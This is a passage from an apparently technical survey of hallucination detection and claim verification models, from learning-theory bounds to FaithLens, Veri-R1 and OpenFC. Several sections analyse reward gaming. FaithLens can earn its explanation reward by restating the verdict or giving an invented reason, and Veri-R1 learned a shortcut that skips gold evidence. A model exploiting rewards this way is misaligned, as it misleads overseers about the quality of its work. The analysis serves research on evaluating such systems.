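Karbasi and colleagues ask what a detector can learn if it has unlimited time and computing power. They describe each possible state of the world as a set of true statements, which they call a language. The detector has a list of candidate languages, but the list doesn't identify the real one, K. It receives the statements in K one at a time, possibly with repetitions, and every true statement appears eventually. It can also check whether any given statement belongs to G, the set of statements the model can output.

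After each new statement, the detector guesses whether G lies entirely within K, which would mean that the model doesn't hallucinate. The detector succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some point on, no matter which candidate is real, what the model outputs, or what order the true statements arrive in.

A detector that sees only valid examples can fail to identify hallucinations. For example, a venue numbers its tickets from 1, the detector sees only valid ticket numbers, and a model claims that every whole number is valid. In one candidate world, the venue issues tickets without end, so the model is right. In each of the other worlds, the venue stops at some number n, so the model is hallucinating.

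An adversary can show the detector ticket 1 repeatedly until it returns "hallucinates", which it must eventually do to be correct in the world with a single ticket. The adversary then repeats ticket 2 until the detector returns "hallucinates" again, moves on to ticket 3, and continues this way forever. The full sequence contains every whole number, so it is a valid sequence for the world with endless tickets, where the model is right. But the detector returns "hallucinates" infinitely often and never settles on the correct verdict, so no detector can handle all of these worlds.

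Telling true statements from false ones is difficult because a true statement can rule out a candidate set of truths that omits it, but can never rule out a set that contains every truth and some falsehoods as well. The same difficulty arises in language identification, which E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967, where a learner must work out from examples which language it is seeing. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detecting false statements is possible for a collection of languages if and only if identification is.

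In the straightforward direction of the proof, a detector that has identified K can search all possible statements for one that is in G but not in K. In the other direction, the learner discards every candidate that lacks a statement it has seen, then runs the detector on the rest, treating each as a model's output. The detector eventually flags the candidates that contain statements outside K, and the learner picks the first candidate on the list that passes both checks.

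Dana Angluin established in 1980 that identification is possible exactly when every language L in the collection has a "tell-tale", a finite set of its statements that no smaller candidate within L contains in full. The endless-ticket world has no tell-tale because any finite set of tickets has a highest number, and the world that stops at that number contains the whole set.

Many collections fail this condition. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) gives the example of all regular languages, the sets of strings that a very simple kind of machine can recognise. As an illustration, Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly state that detection is impossible when the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, and so on. The number i is a tell-tale for the multiples of i, and a detector can identify the language by taking the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has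 seen. The error doesn't affect the proof.

### What labelled false examples add

Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection becomes possible for every countable collection if the detector also receives false statements labelled as false. Their detector returns "hallucinates" if the model's output set contains any statement that has arrived with the label "false", and "does not hallucinate" otherwise. If the venue stops at ticket 500, the detector eventually receives the label "false" for ticket 501, which the model accepts, and correctly returns "hallucinates" from then on. If the tickets are endless, no such label ever arrives, and the detector correctly returns "does not hallucinate" from the start.

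Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training on human feedback and labelled errors. The support is limited because their detector does not generalise. It looks up each labelled falsehood, and its guarantee depends on every false statement eventually arriving with a label. A model tuned for detection gets a limited set of labelled examples and has to extend what it learns to new statements. The questions that Karbasi and colleagues leave open include how many false examples this takes and what happens if some labels are wrong.

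### Finite lists, structured facts and search

Correct examples are enough for detection in some settings. Any finite collection of candidate worlds satisfies Angluin's condition, so the impossibility result does not apply when there are only finitely many possible statements. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore overstates the result by calling detection from correct examples provably impossible without mentioning such exceptions.

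Detection is also easier when facts exclude one another. If every candidate world gives each person exactly one birthday, no world's facts are a subset of another's, and a single true date shows that the other 364 are false. Citizenships, as in FEVER's claim "Shakira is Canadian", don't exclude one another. In a finite world, a detector could treat that claim as false until a true statement showed otherwise, and its verdict would eventually be right. However, it could never determine when it had seen enough statements, so the guarantee is of little use to someone who needs a verdict on one claim now. The detector in this theory also judges a model's entire output, so its verdict does not identify which statements are false.

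Neither paper's limits on learning apply directly to a detector that searches for evidence on the claim it is checking. If a person's birthday did not appear in its training data, the detector has to guess only until it finds a page that gives the date. Kalai and colleagues caution that search may not help with mistakes such as miscounting the letters in a word, and that a model may still guess when a search finds nothing. Both papers also assume error-free training data and statements that are either true or false, whereas a detector that searches the web has to handle pages that are wrong and claims that the evidence doesn't settle.

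## Training small models to judge a claim and explain the verdict, 2023 to 2025

A detector that searches for evidence needs a model to compare each claim with the text it finds. Using a large chat model for every comparison is expensive, so researchers trained much smaller models for the job between 2023 and 2025. FactCHD's tuned detectors already wrote explanations from memory in 2023, but most of the small models that check claims against documents returned only a label.

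### Checkers that return a label

AlignScore, a 2023 classifier with 355 million weights, learned from 4.7 million examples. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), these came from seven existing tasks, including question answering, paraphrase detection and fact verification. AlignScore splits the document into chunks of about 350 tokens (words or parts of words) and the text being checked into sentences. It scores each sentence against every chunk, keeps the highest score for each sentence, and averages those scores. Averaging can hide an error. If nine sentences score 0.95 and one scores 0.05, the average is still 0.86.

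*MiniCheck* needed far fewer examples. It used 14,000 synthetic ones and 21,000 text pairs from the ANLI dataset, chosen because earlier models had misjudged them. For some of the synthetic examples, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support a claim only when combined. For instance, one sentence might date a museum to 1890 and the other might date the town hall to 1912, which together support the claim that the museum is older. GPT-4 then wrote one document with both sentences and another that lacks one of them and so doesn't support the claim. For the remaining synthetic examples, GPT-4 judged whether a real document still supported a summary after a sentence was deleted from it.

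The best of the original MiniCheck models has 770 million weights. It reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7% on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten datasets, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims a detector accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. Running the test cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FactCG*, found that MiniCheck's synthetic claims were simpler than real ones. They used GPT-4o to turn documents into networks of related facts and counted how many linked facts each claim drew on. Only one was needed for 71% of the claims MiniCheck had generated from documents, compared with 43% to 51% of the claims language models had written in ordinary tasks. They therefore generated claims that needed three or four linked facts, and also converted existing multi-hop questions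 into claims. They made most of the unsupported examples by having GPT-4o remove one of the necessary facts from the document, which determined the label without a model having to judge it.

The FactCG paper also tested whether detectors used all the evidence, by taking supported claims that needed at least two sentences from a document and deleting one of those sentences. A detector that combines the evidence should accept the claim before the deletion and reject it afterwards. The best FactCG model did so for 34% of the claims, compared with 27% for the MiniCheck model of the same design and 14% for AlignScore. Of the claims that FactCG had correctly accepted, it still accepted 55% after the deletion. Many of its correct verdicts therefore didn't depend on the full evidence, and a user who sees only the label can't know this.

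In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) introduced ClearCheck, which can write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. They had found that a later MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters did poorly on claims that need complex reasoning, such as those in HoVer. To build ClearCheck, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 57,000 ANLI examples and about 25,000 synthetic multi-hop examples, with reasoning written by a Llama model about fifty times larger. Writing out the reasoning did not change ClearCheck's scores, but it let people look for mistakes.

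### HalluDial: explanations written by GPT-4

A more direct way to obtain explanations is to include them in the training labels. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *HalluDial*, a dataset of 146,856 dialogue responses, each with a passage of background knowledge and a verdict. If the response contains an error, a rationale also identifies the false part and explains what is wrong. In one example, the response puts the number of employees in the Chicago area at around a million, but the passage puts it at more than four million. The rationale identifies the understatement and cites the passage.

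The dataset has two parts. For the larger one, five language models wrote 91,785 responses without being asked to make errors, and GPT-4 found errors in 21,706 of them. For the smaller one, GPT-4 deliberately wrote 36,714 false responses with rationales, and Luo and colleagues added 18,357 correct responses from an existing dialogue dataset. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 60% of the data to make a detector called HalluJudge.

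On the rest of the data, HalluJudge had a macro-F1 of 84.92, ahead of 80.16 for the best version of GPT-4 tested. But the average hides a large difference between the two parts:

| Macro-F1 | Errors written on request | Errors made in ordinary responses |
|---|---|---|
| HalluJudge | 98.05 | 58.60 |
| Best GPT-4 version | 80.51 | 72.18 |

About 24% of the ordinary responses contain errors. This rate, combined with the reported accuracy and average recall, implies that HalluJudge detected only about 18% of those errors, while GPT-4 detected about 46%. These figures measure agreement with GPT-4, since another version of GPT-4 supplied the labels.

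Luo and colleagues suggest that HalluJudge may be too small for the harder part. It may also have learned to recognise GPT-4's style. In the part with errors written on request, GPT-4 wrote all of the false responses and none of the correct ones, so a detector could do well without checking any facts. GPT-4 was not trained on these examples, and its scores on the two parts are much closer together than HalluJudge's.

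The rationales look better than the verdicts. Two people and GPT-4o judged 93.65% of HalluJudge's rationales accurate, compared with 89.41% of GPT-4's. However, they saw only responses that the detector had flagged, so the many errors that HalluJudge missed did not lower its score.

### How FaithLens learned to explain

Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model to write its reasoning, then an explanation for the user, and finally a verdict. They used FactCG's training data, which include the ANLI and synthetic examples from MiniCheck. Since these data contain only labels, Si and colleagues had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, write the reasoning and explanations. They then applied three filters to the 35,554 examples meant for supervised fine-tuning:

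| Filter | Examples removed | Examples left |
|---|---|---|
| Label correctness | 14,258 | 21,296 |
| Explanation quality | 4,363 | 16,933 |
| Diversity | 5,004 | 11,929 |

The label filter removes an example if DeepSeek's verdict differs from the dataset's label. It removed 40% of the examples, which is surprisingly high given that the model later scored 84.4 on the test data. The ANLI examples are hard by design, and some of the labels may be wrong. The filter can't distinguish difficult examples from mislabelled ones, so it removes both. Si and colleagues acknowledge that this can leave too many easy examples.

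The quality filter tests whether an explanation makes the untuned Llama model more confident in the correct label. It compares the label's perplexity with and without the explanation, where the model sees the document, the claim and DeepSeek's reasoning both times. For a label that is a single token, perplexity is

PPL = 1 / p

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If the explanation raises p from 0.80 to 0.90, perplexity falls from 1.25 to 1.11 and the example stays in. Any fall is enough, however small.

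For the diversity filter, Si and colleagues grouped the examples into ten clusters by meaning and took the most central example of each. They then put each candidate into the prompt as a worked example and kept it if it lowered the perplexity of the correct label for at least five of the ten central examples. The filter tests whether a candidate helps with several kinds of claim, but doesn't directly measure how different it is from the other examples.

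Filtering had a large effect. When Si and colleagues used unfiltered data for supervised fine-tuning, the finished model reached a macro-F1 of 81.2, lower than the 83.4 it reached when they skipped that step. A likely reason is that DeepSeek's explanation argued for the opposite of the dataset's label in 40% of the unfiltered examples.

### GRPO and the three rewards

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate explanations, including mediocre ones. Si and colleagues therefore continued with reinforcement learning on FactCG's 16,714 multi-hop examples. In this stage, the model writes its own outputs and training makes the better ones more likely.

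Their method was group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to the DeepSeekMath project. Older methods usually train a second model, the critic, to predict how well an output should score. GRPO instead samples several outputs for the same input and compares them with each other. The advantage of output i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r + δ)

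where r is the list of rewards in the group and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes an output with a positive advantage more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely.

For each output, the quantity to maximise is

min(wᵢAᵢ, clip(wᵢ, 0.8, 1.2)Aᵢ)

where wᵢ is the output's probability under the current model divided by its probability before the update. The clip function limits this ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2, so there is nothing more to gain from making a good output over 1.2 times as likely in one update. A further penalty discourages the model from moving far from its fine-tuned starting point.

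FaithLens samples seven outputs per input. Each can earn up to three points, one for each of these rewards:

- **Correctness:** the verdict matches the label.
- **Explanation:** an untuned Llama-3.1-8B, which Si and colleagues call the novice, returns the right label after reading the document, the claim and the explanation.
- **Format:** the reasoning, explanation and verdict are each inside the required tags.

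One of Si and colleagues' test items can show how this works. The claim dates the film *Tom and Jerry: A Nutcracker Tale* to 1940, while the document dates it to 2007, so the correct verdict is "not supported". Suppose the model writes these seven outputs:

| Output | Correctness | Explanation | Format | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, cites 2007 against 1940 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | +1.32 |
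| Right verdict, explains only that "the claim is not supported" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | +1.32 |
| Right verdict, vague summary that misleads the novice | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Right verdict, cites both dates, tags missing around the reasoning | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong verdict, but mentions 2007 and so helps the novice | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong verdict, explains that every detail matches | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.32 |
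| Wrong verdict, discusses only the animation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.32 |

The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.756, so a score one point above the mean gives an advantage of 1 / 0.756, or 1.32. The three rewards count equally, so a wrong verdict with a helpful explanation gets the same total reward as a right verdict with an unhelpful one.

The size of an advantage also depends on the rest of the group. If all seven outputs earn 3 points, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the comparison. If six earn 3 and one earns 2, the lower-scoring output gets an advantage of −2.45, although it is only one point behind. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists this extra weight on nearly uniform groups among GRPO's biases. *OR Else* (2026) describes another bias, a tendency to favour longer responses, which a later variant called Dr. GRPO tries to correct. Longer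 explanations could also do well in Si and colleagues' evaluation, because one of their quality criteria is richness of detail.

### How well FaithLens detects errors

Si and colleagues tested FaithLens on 12 datasets, HoVer and 11 from LLM-AggreFact, in a version from which Seo and colleagues had removed ambiguous claims and corrected wrong labels. The average macro-F1 scores were:

| Model | Macro-F1 |
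|---|---|
| FaithLens, 8 billion weights | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 84.4 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion weights | 80.7 |
| ClearCheck | 80.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B tuned on the labels alone | 79.1 |
| FactCG | 78.2 |
| AlignScore | 75.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untuned | 56.3 |

FaithLens scored 30.1 points higher than the untuned model. Ordinary training on the same labels, without explanations, produced 22.8 points of that gain, and the explanations, filters and reinforcement learning together added the other 7.3. The procedure also worked with other base models, raising a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score from 73.3 to 83.4.

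FaithLens's lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to mean much. The 12 datasets hold about 1,260 claims, so three or four different verdicts could erase it. GPT-5.2 also answered without worked examples, while FaithLens had trained on thousands. Nine examples in the prompt raised GPT-4o's score from 76.1 to 82.5 and that of the older reasoning model o1 from 76.8 to 85.1. Si and colleagues report no such test for GPT-5.2, which might well have overtaken FaithLens with examples. The stronger argument for FaithLens is that it costs about $0.10 to check 1,200 claims, compared with $15.30 for GPT-5.2.

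Removing parts of the training shows what each contributed. Explanation quality here is a score out of 100 from GPT-4.1:

| Version | Detection | Explanation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Full FaithLens | 86.4 | 90.4 |
| Without the explanation reward | 85.7 | 84.7 |
| Without reinforcement learning | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| Without the explanation filter | 85.8 | 83.4 |

Most of the improvement in detection from reinforcement learning came without the explanation reward. Adding that reward raised the explanation score by 5.7 points but detection by only 0.7 points, a difference of about eight verdicts that could be due to chance.

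Writing the reasoning first also improved detection. When Si and colleagues left the reasoning out of supervised fine-tuning and trained the model to go straight to the explanation, its detection score before reinforcement learning fell from 82.6 to 75.8.

### Earning the explanation reward by stating the verdict

The second output in the Tom and Jerry example received the full reward even though its explanation gives no reason for the verdict. This is possible because the published prompt gives the novice the document, the claim and the entire explanation, with an instruction to use the explanation to answer. Neither the prompt nor the reward formula removes a verdict stated in the explanation. If the novice relies on the statement "the claim is not supported", it returns the right label and the explanation earns its point. An explanation with an invented reason can also earn the point.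 For example, one that dates the film to 2012 would lead the novice to reject 1940.

In the extreme case, every explanation states the output's verdict and the novice always copies it. The explanation reward then equals the correctness reward for every output. The total becomes

r = 2 × correctness + format

If all the outputs have the right format, doubling the correctness reward also doubles the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. The explanation reward would then have no effect, so removing it should change the results only by random variation between training runs.

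The 5.7-point fall in explanation quality suggests that the novice did not simply copy the verdict every time, and that the reward influenced how the model wrote. It doesn't show that the model learned to give better evidence, because the reward could also have led it to state its conclusion more clearly, which would help the novice and might raise a grader's score. Si and colleagues' two published FaithLens explanations cite relevant evidence, but both also state the verdict.

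Using a more capable reader doesn't solve the problem. Explanation quality fell to 86.5 when DeepSeek-V3.2-Think replaced the novice. Si and colleagues suggest that a strong model can find the answer itself despite a bad explanation, so bad explanations earn the reward too. The design needs a reader that depends on the explanation, but such a reader is also likely to accept a verdict given without reasons. Deleting statements of the verdict from the explanation before the novice reads it would make the test more demanding. A simpler check would be to give the novice only the verdict and count how often that earns the reward, but Si and colleagues report no such comparison.

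### How GPT-4.1 graded the explanations

GPT-4.1 graded only the explanations that accompanied a correct verdict, scoring them from 1 to 5 for readability, helpfulness and informativeness. Its prompt identified the verdict as correct. The quality score therefore leaves out the explanations most likely to mislead a user, those that make a wrong verdict sound convincing. It also compares models on different claims, because each model got a different set of verdicts right.

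None of the three criteria directly measures whether the explanation is true. Informativeness rewards detail "even beyond what is strictly needed to justify the conclusion", so a long explanation can score well for material that has little to do with the verdict. GPT-5.2 scored 94.4 overall, FaithLens 90.4, GPT-4o 84.1 and ClearCheck's written reasoning 77.3. FaithLens again scored 90.4 when GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-4.1 as the grader, so its result doesn't depend on using GPT-4.1.

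Three students also compared explanations from FaithLens and GPT-4o for 120 claims. They preferred FaithLens for informativeness in 47% of cases and GPT-4o in 12%, with ties in the rest. For helpfulness, they preferred FaithLens in 43% and GPT-4o in 13%. For readability, they preferred GPT-4o in 23% and FaithLens in 15%. These results suggest that FaithLens gives more detail than GPT-4o, a 2024 model, but no human evaluators compared it with GPT-5.2.

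### From supplied documents to facts about the world

Like MiniCheck, FaithLens gives contradicted and merely unsupported claims the same label. One of Si and colleagues' examples is the claim that two US laws, the Lanham Act and the FTC Act, prohibit unfair or deceptive advertising. The document covers the FTC Act but never mentions the Lanham Act, so FaithLens returns "not supported", although the Lanham Act does prohibit false advertising.

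The explanation can keep a user from mistaking this verdict for a finding of factual error. The Lanham Act and the Tom and Jerry film get the same label, but the reason given for the first is that the document doesn't mention the law, and the reason given for the second is a conflicting date. A reader can see from this that only the film's date contradicts the evidence, which a program that reads only the labels can't detect.

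The training data also make the "unsupported" label a poor indicator of contradiction. In most of the synthetic unsupported examples from MiniCheck and FactCG, the document lacks a necessary fact but contains nothing that conflicts with the claim. The ANLI examples include contradictions, but they aren't labeled separately. HalluDial's "factuality" errors contradict the supplied passage, so they don't test a detector's world knowledge.

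FaithLens could still help to check facts about the world if a search step first found the evidence. Some of its test data come close to this use. FactCheck-GPT, for instance, pairs claims from language models' answers to search queries with evidence that its creators collected afterwards. FaithLens scored 92.4 on it and GPT-5.2 scored 93.5. But the test set supplied the evidence, and FaithLens was not trained to find it. Other researchers have since trained models to search as well as judge claims, rewarding them for selecting the right evidence.

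## Training models to search for evidence before giving a verdict, 2025 to 2026

Since 2025, researchers have trained single models both to find the evidence and to judge the claim. The model receives only a claim and writes a search query. After reading the results, it searches again, opens a page, or returns a verdict. A model that judges evidence well can still fail if it searches for the wrong thing.

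Training is also harder, because you can't tell from a wrong verdict which step caused it, and a correct verdict may be a lucky guess. Researchers have therefore tried rewarding the choice of evidence or the search steps as well as the verdict.

### AVeriTeC and its four labels

FEVER's annotators wrote their claims from Wikipedia, so that was the obvious place to look for evidence. For a more realistic test, *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) collected 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. For each claim, an annotator wrote questions and answered them from web pages. A second annotator, who saw only the claim and these answers, then chose a verdict and wrote a justification. If this verdict differed from the first annotator's, new annotators repeated the work, and the claim was dropped if they also disagreed.

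The labels are "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". Suppose someone claims crime in a city fell last year. If police records show a fall but a reliable survey of victims shows a rise, the evidence conflicts. If nobody has published figures, there isn't enough evidence. Further searching might turn up the missing figures, but it may never settle a disagreement between two good sources. The fourth label also covers cherry-picked claims, which are technically true but mislead by leaving out important context. About 62% of the test claims are refuted, and the last two labels make up only about 6% each.

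Like FEVER, AVeriTeC gives credit for a verdict only if the evidence is good enough. Because the same fact can appear on many web pages, AVeriTeC compares the wording of the evidence instead of page names. It pairs the system's questions and answers with the reference ones and measures their similarity with METEOR, a word-overlap score that allows for synonyms. The average score must be at least 0.25.

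This rule is strict for such an imprecise measure. When two groups of annotators worked separately on the same 100 claims, their questions and answers had an average match score of only 0.22. For a claim about drinking in South Africa, one annotator recorded the country's rank within Africa and another the litres consumed per person. Either could be valid evidence, but the two answers share few words.

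Schlichtkrull and colleagues' first system reached 49% accuracy when given the gold evidence. When it had to search for evidence itself, it earned credit on only 15% of claims. In a manual check of 20 claims, its searches had found useful evidence for 9, while searches using the annotators' questions would have found it for 16. Much of the difficulty was therefore in knowing what to ask, which prompting alone may not teach a small model.

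### Veri-R1: withholding credit when evidence is missing

He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, trained models with 3 billion weights to search a fixed collection of documents. The model first writes a plan. It can then search up to three times, reasoning about the results after each search. Its answer consists of a label and a list of evidence items. Training uses GRPO, the method behind FaithLens, with this reward:

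reward = w × label + evidence + format

The label part is 2 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, and the format part is 1 if the output follows the required layout. The evidence part compares the items that the model chose with the gold items:

evidence = (number of items in both lists) / (number of items in either list)

Missing a gold item or adding a wrong one lowers this fraction. The remaining term, the validity weight w, is 1 if the model found all the gold evidence, 0.5 if it found more than half, and 0 otherwise. For claims whose gold label is "not enough information", w is always 1.

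Take a supported claim with three gold items. A model that finds two of them, adds one wrong item and returns the correct label earns 2.5 of a possible 4 points:

| Answer | Label × w | Evidence | Format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right label, all three items | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Right label, all three and a wrong one | 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 3.75 |
| Right label, two and a wrong one | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
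| Right label, one item | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Wrong label, one item | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Wrong label, all three items | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A model that finds only one of the three gold items gets no credit for a correct verdict. This discourages guessing, but it relies heavily on the gold list. If a claim has two gold items, finding one is exactly half, which is not enough to get credit for a correct verdict. A model also gets no credit if it proves its verdict with a good passage that the annotators missed.

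He and colleagues tested the models on five datasets. Joint accuracy counts an answer only if the label is right and the evidence list is exactly the gold one. These are the percentages for Qwen2.5, with GPT-4o for comparison:

| | FEVEROUS | EX-FEVER | FEVER | SciFact | HoVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights, untrained | 16.89 | 17.62 | 19.00 | 22.78 | 46.30 |
| Fine-tuned on GPT-4o's reasoning | 16.33 | 17.62 | 19.89 | 23.77 | 44.30 |
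| Reinforcement learning, evidence supplied | 19.16 | 18.00 | 30.11 | 28.41 | 45.80 |
| Reinforcement learning with search | 28.91 | 31.69 | 49.11 | 38.82 | 53.70 |
| 7 billion weights, untrained | 14.17 | 14.96 | 26.00 | 24.33 | 53.60 |
| GPT-4o | 26.64 | 24.71 | 41.11 | 38.26 | 59.30 |

The model trained on claims from FEVEROUS and EX-FEVER, so familiarity with one dataset's claims does not fully explain its 30-point gain on FEVER. Practice at searching mattered, since the same rewards helped much less when the model was given the evidence in training and had to search for it only in the test. Imitating GPT-4o's reasoning hardly helped.

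The small model's lead over GPT-4o on four datasets comes partly from the strict evidence rule, which penalizes extra items. Without that penalty, GPT-4o is ahead on every dataset except EX-FEVER. It also chose the right label more often on those four datasets. Veri-R1 trained the small model to leave out unnecessary evidence, and GPT-4o did not have this training.

The results for each label are less encouraging. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the trained model's joint accuracy was 90.30% for "not enough information" but only 11.39% for supported claims and 14.77% for refuted ones. Both the test and the reward relax the evidence requirement for "not enough information", so this label is easier to score on. For refuted claims, which matter most for finding contradictions, joint accuracy rose from 1.67% to 46.67% on FEVER but reached only about 11% on FEVEROUS and EX-FEVER.

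Two further experiments each removed one part of the reward. Without the evidence reward, the quality of the chosen evidence improved for about 40 training steps and then declined. Without the validity weight, the Qwen model began to skip gold evidence after about 60 steps, apparently because it had found a shortcut to the right label. Both effects appear in He and colleagues' training curves, which don't establish how much each part adds to the final test scores.

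They had also filtered the data by giving GPT-4o each claim with its evidence and keeping the claim only if GPT-4o returned exactly the right label and evidence. About 70% of claims passed. The filter removes faulty items, such as a claim about a Honda racing event whose only evidence describes a Honda motorcycle. But it also removes sound claims that GPT-4o found difficult, which makes the remaining set easier.

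Scores on filtered claims are therefore higher than they would be on the full datasets, and the filter favours GPT-4o in particular. This clearly affects HoVer, where He and colleagues used GPT-4o to select the test claims and kept only those that need two articles. It's less clear whether the other test sets were filtered. He and colleagues say the filter is partly meant to make evaluation credible, but they don't mention it when describing the FEVER and SciFact test sets.

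### OpenFC: searching the live web

The web contains far more irrelevant or misleading text than a fixed collection. In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to search Google and read web pages, with up to 30 tool calls (searches or page visits) per claim. The model then returns one of four labels and a short reason.

Their search tool removes pages published after the claim and pages it can't date. It also blocks fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact, and the fact-checking sections of news sites. Otherwise the model could copy a journalist's verdict, which wouldn't exist for a false sentence a chatbot has just written.

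Access to fact-checking sites can make a large difference to accuracy. The system in *ToE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) judged 24 of 30 claims correctly when it could consult both these sites and Wikipedia, and 17 when it could consult neither. The test is small and doesn't separate the effects of the two kinds of source, but it suggests that scores from systems with and without such access aren't comparable.

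OpenFC's training has two stages. In the first, Tongyi-DeepResearch, a 30-billion-parameter search model, worked through claims from AVeriTeC, SciFact and the numerical-claims dataset QuanTemp++. From the second step on, GPT-5.1 reviewed each proposed step before the system carried it out. GPT-5.1 could correct the reasoning, replace a poor query or reject a premature verdict. It had no access to the gold label, and when it rejected a verdict, the search model had to write a new one.

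Correcting a step early changes what follows, because a better query returns different pages. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the 4,361 attempts that reached the correct verdict after more than three tool calls.

The second stage is reinforcement learning on 7,483 claims that the tuned model had failed at least once in three tries. A correct verdict earns 1 point and a valid format 0.05. An efficiency bonus of up to 0.15 depends on the number of tool calls, t:

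bonus = 0.15 × 2^(−⌊(t − t_min) / 2⌋)

The brackets mean rounding down, and t_min is the fewest calls in any correct attempt at the same claim, counting only attempts with more than three calls. If three correct attempts use 5, 6 and 9 calls, the first two get the full 0.15 and the third gets 0.0375. Attempts with three calls or fewer get no bonus, so the model can't gain from stopping immediately.

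Under the formula, an attempt can earn the bonus even if its verdict is wrong, as long as another attempt at the same claim was correct. A wrong attempt with five calls would still earn 0.15, though this is small compared with the point it lost. A larger gap is that the reward doesn't depend on what the evidence contains. OpenFC learns to choose good evidence only from the corrected examples and from whatever helps it reach the right verdict.

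### How OpenFC compares with other systems

Averaged over six datasets, OpenFC reached 70.39% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 63.30:

| System | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFC | 70.39 | 63.30 |
| GPT-5.4 with its own web search | 64.97 | 54.33 |
| MiroThink, 30 billion weights | 60.47 | 51.28 |
| OpenFC after the first stage | 57.73 | 50.38 |
| GPT-5.4 without search | 56.34 | 46.84 |
| DEFAME, a pipeline using GPT-5.1 | 53.43 | 45.86 |
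| Tongyi-DeepResearch, 30 billion weights | 52.35 | 44.94 |
| Qwen3-8B with search, untuned | 50.60 | 45.19 |
| ClaimCheck, a pipeline using GPT-5.1 | 49.74 | 44.63 |

OpenFC's lead over GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since superseded, comes almost entirely from the three datasets that supplied OpenFC's training claims. OpenFC averages 84.1% on those datasets, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.4 with search. On the three datasets not used in training, OpenFC averages 56.7% and GPT-5.4 averages 56.1%. Training raised the average on these three from untuned Qwen3-8B's 42.4%, but only to about GPT-5.4's level.

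GPT-5.4 may also have had an advantage because it used OpenAI's own search, while the block on fact-checking sites covered only the systems that shared OpenFC's search tools. The figure for ClaimCheck, however, may be too low. On AVeriTeC's 500 development claims, Wang and colleagues measured 47.40% for it with GPT-5.1, while *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports 67.0% with the older o4-mini. The same paper reports 75.2% for HerO, a pipeline built on a 70-billion-weight Llama model. OpenFC scored nearly the same on these claims, 75.40%, with a much smaller model.

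On AVeriTeC, OpenFC is good at recognising refuted claims, with an F1 of 84.28, but much worse when the evidence doesn't give a clear answer. It identified only 4 of the 35 claims that lacked enough evidence and 10 of the 38 with conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. Its prompt may be partly responsible, because it defines conflicting evidence as a disagreement between credible sources and doesn't mention cherry-picking. A claim that is true but misleading would fit "supported" under those instructions.

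Wang and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the method left out, once each. ClaimPlus, a set of 160 recent claims, supplied no training data:

| Version | AVeriTeC accuracy | AVeriTeC macro-F1 | ClaimPlus accuracy | ClaimPlus macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage, uncorrected examples | 65.80 | 43.14 | 60.00 | 48.95 |
| First stage, corrected examples | 66.20 | 46.49 | 62.50 | 53.82 |
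| Then ordinary GRPO | 71.60 | 37.80 | 52.50 | 35.84 |
| Then GRPO with label weights | 74.00 | 41.37 | 58.75 | 40.88 |
| Then GRPO with the efficiency bonus | 70.60 | 40.68 | 60.00 | 45.13 |
| Then GRPO with both | 75.40 | 52.20 | 65.63 | 62.17 |

GPT-5.1's corrections helped modestly on these two datasets. Ordinary GRPO raised accuracy on AVeriTeC but lowered macro-F1, probably because the model was neglecting the rarer labels. The label weights counter this by making updates 1.5 times as large for claims with too little evidence and 1.2 times as large for claims with conflicting evidence. Adding a bonus for short searches to a version that already had label weights raised macro-F1 on ClaimPlus by 21 points, but the reason is less obvious. With 160 claims and one training run per version, chance may account for some of the gain.

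### Rewarding the stages of a search

OpenFC's reward is the same for a thorough search and a lucky one of equal length. In *From Verdict to Process*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) divided the work into three stages and rewarded each one. Their system, ProFact, first writes up to five questions about a claim and is scored on how closely they match AVeriTeC's gold questions. It then searches a stored collection of web pages, answers the questions, and is scored on how closely the questions and answers together match the gold ones. Finally, it earns 1 point for the right verdict. The match scores use METEOR, as AVeriTeC does.

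Yang and colleagues trained four models with all three rewards and again with the verdict reward alone. The AVeriTeC score is the share of claims with both the right verdict and sufficiently similar evidence:

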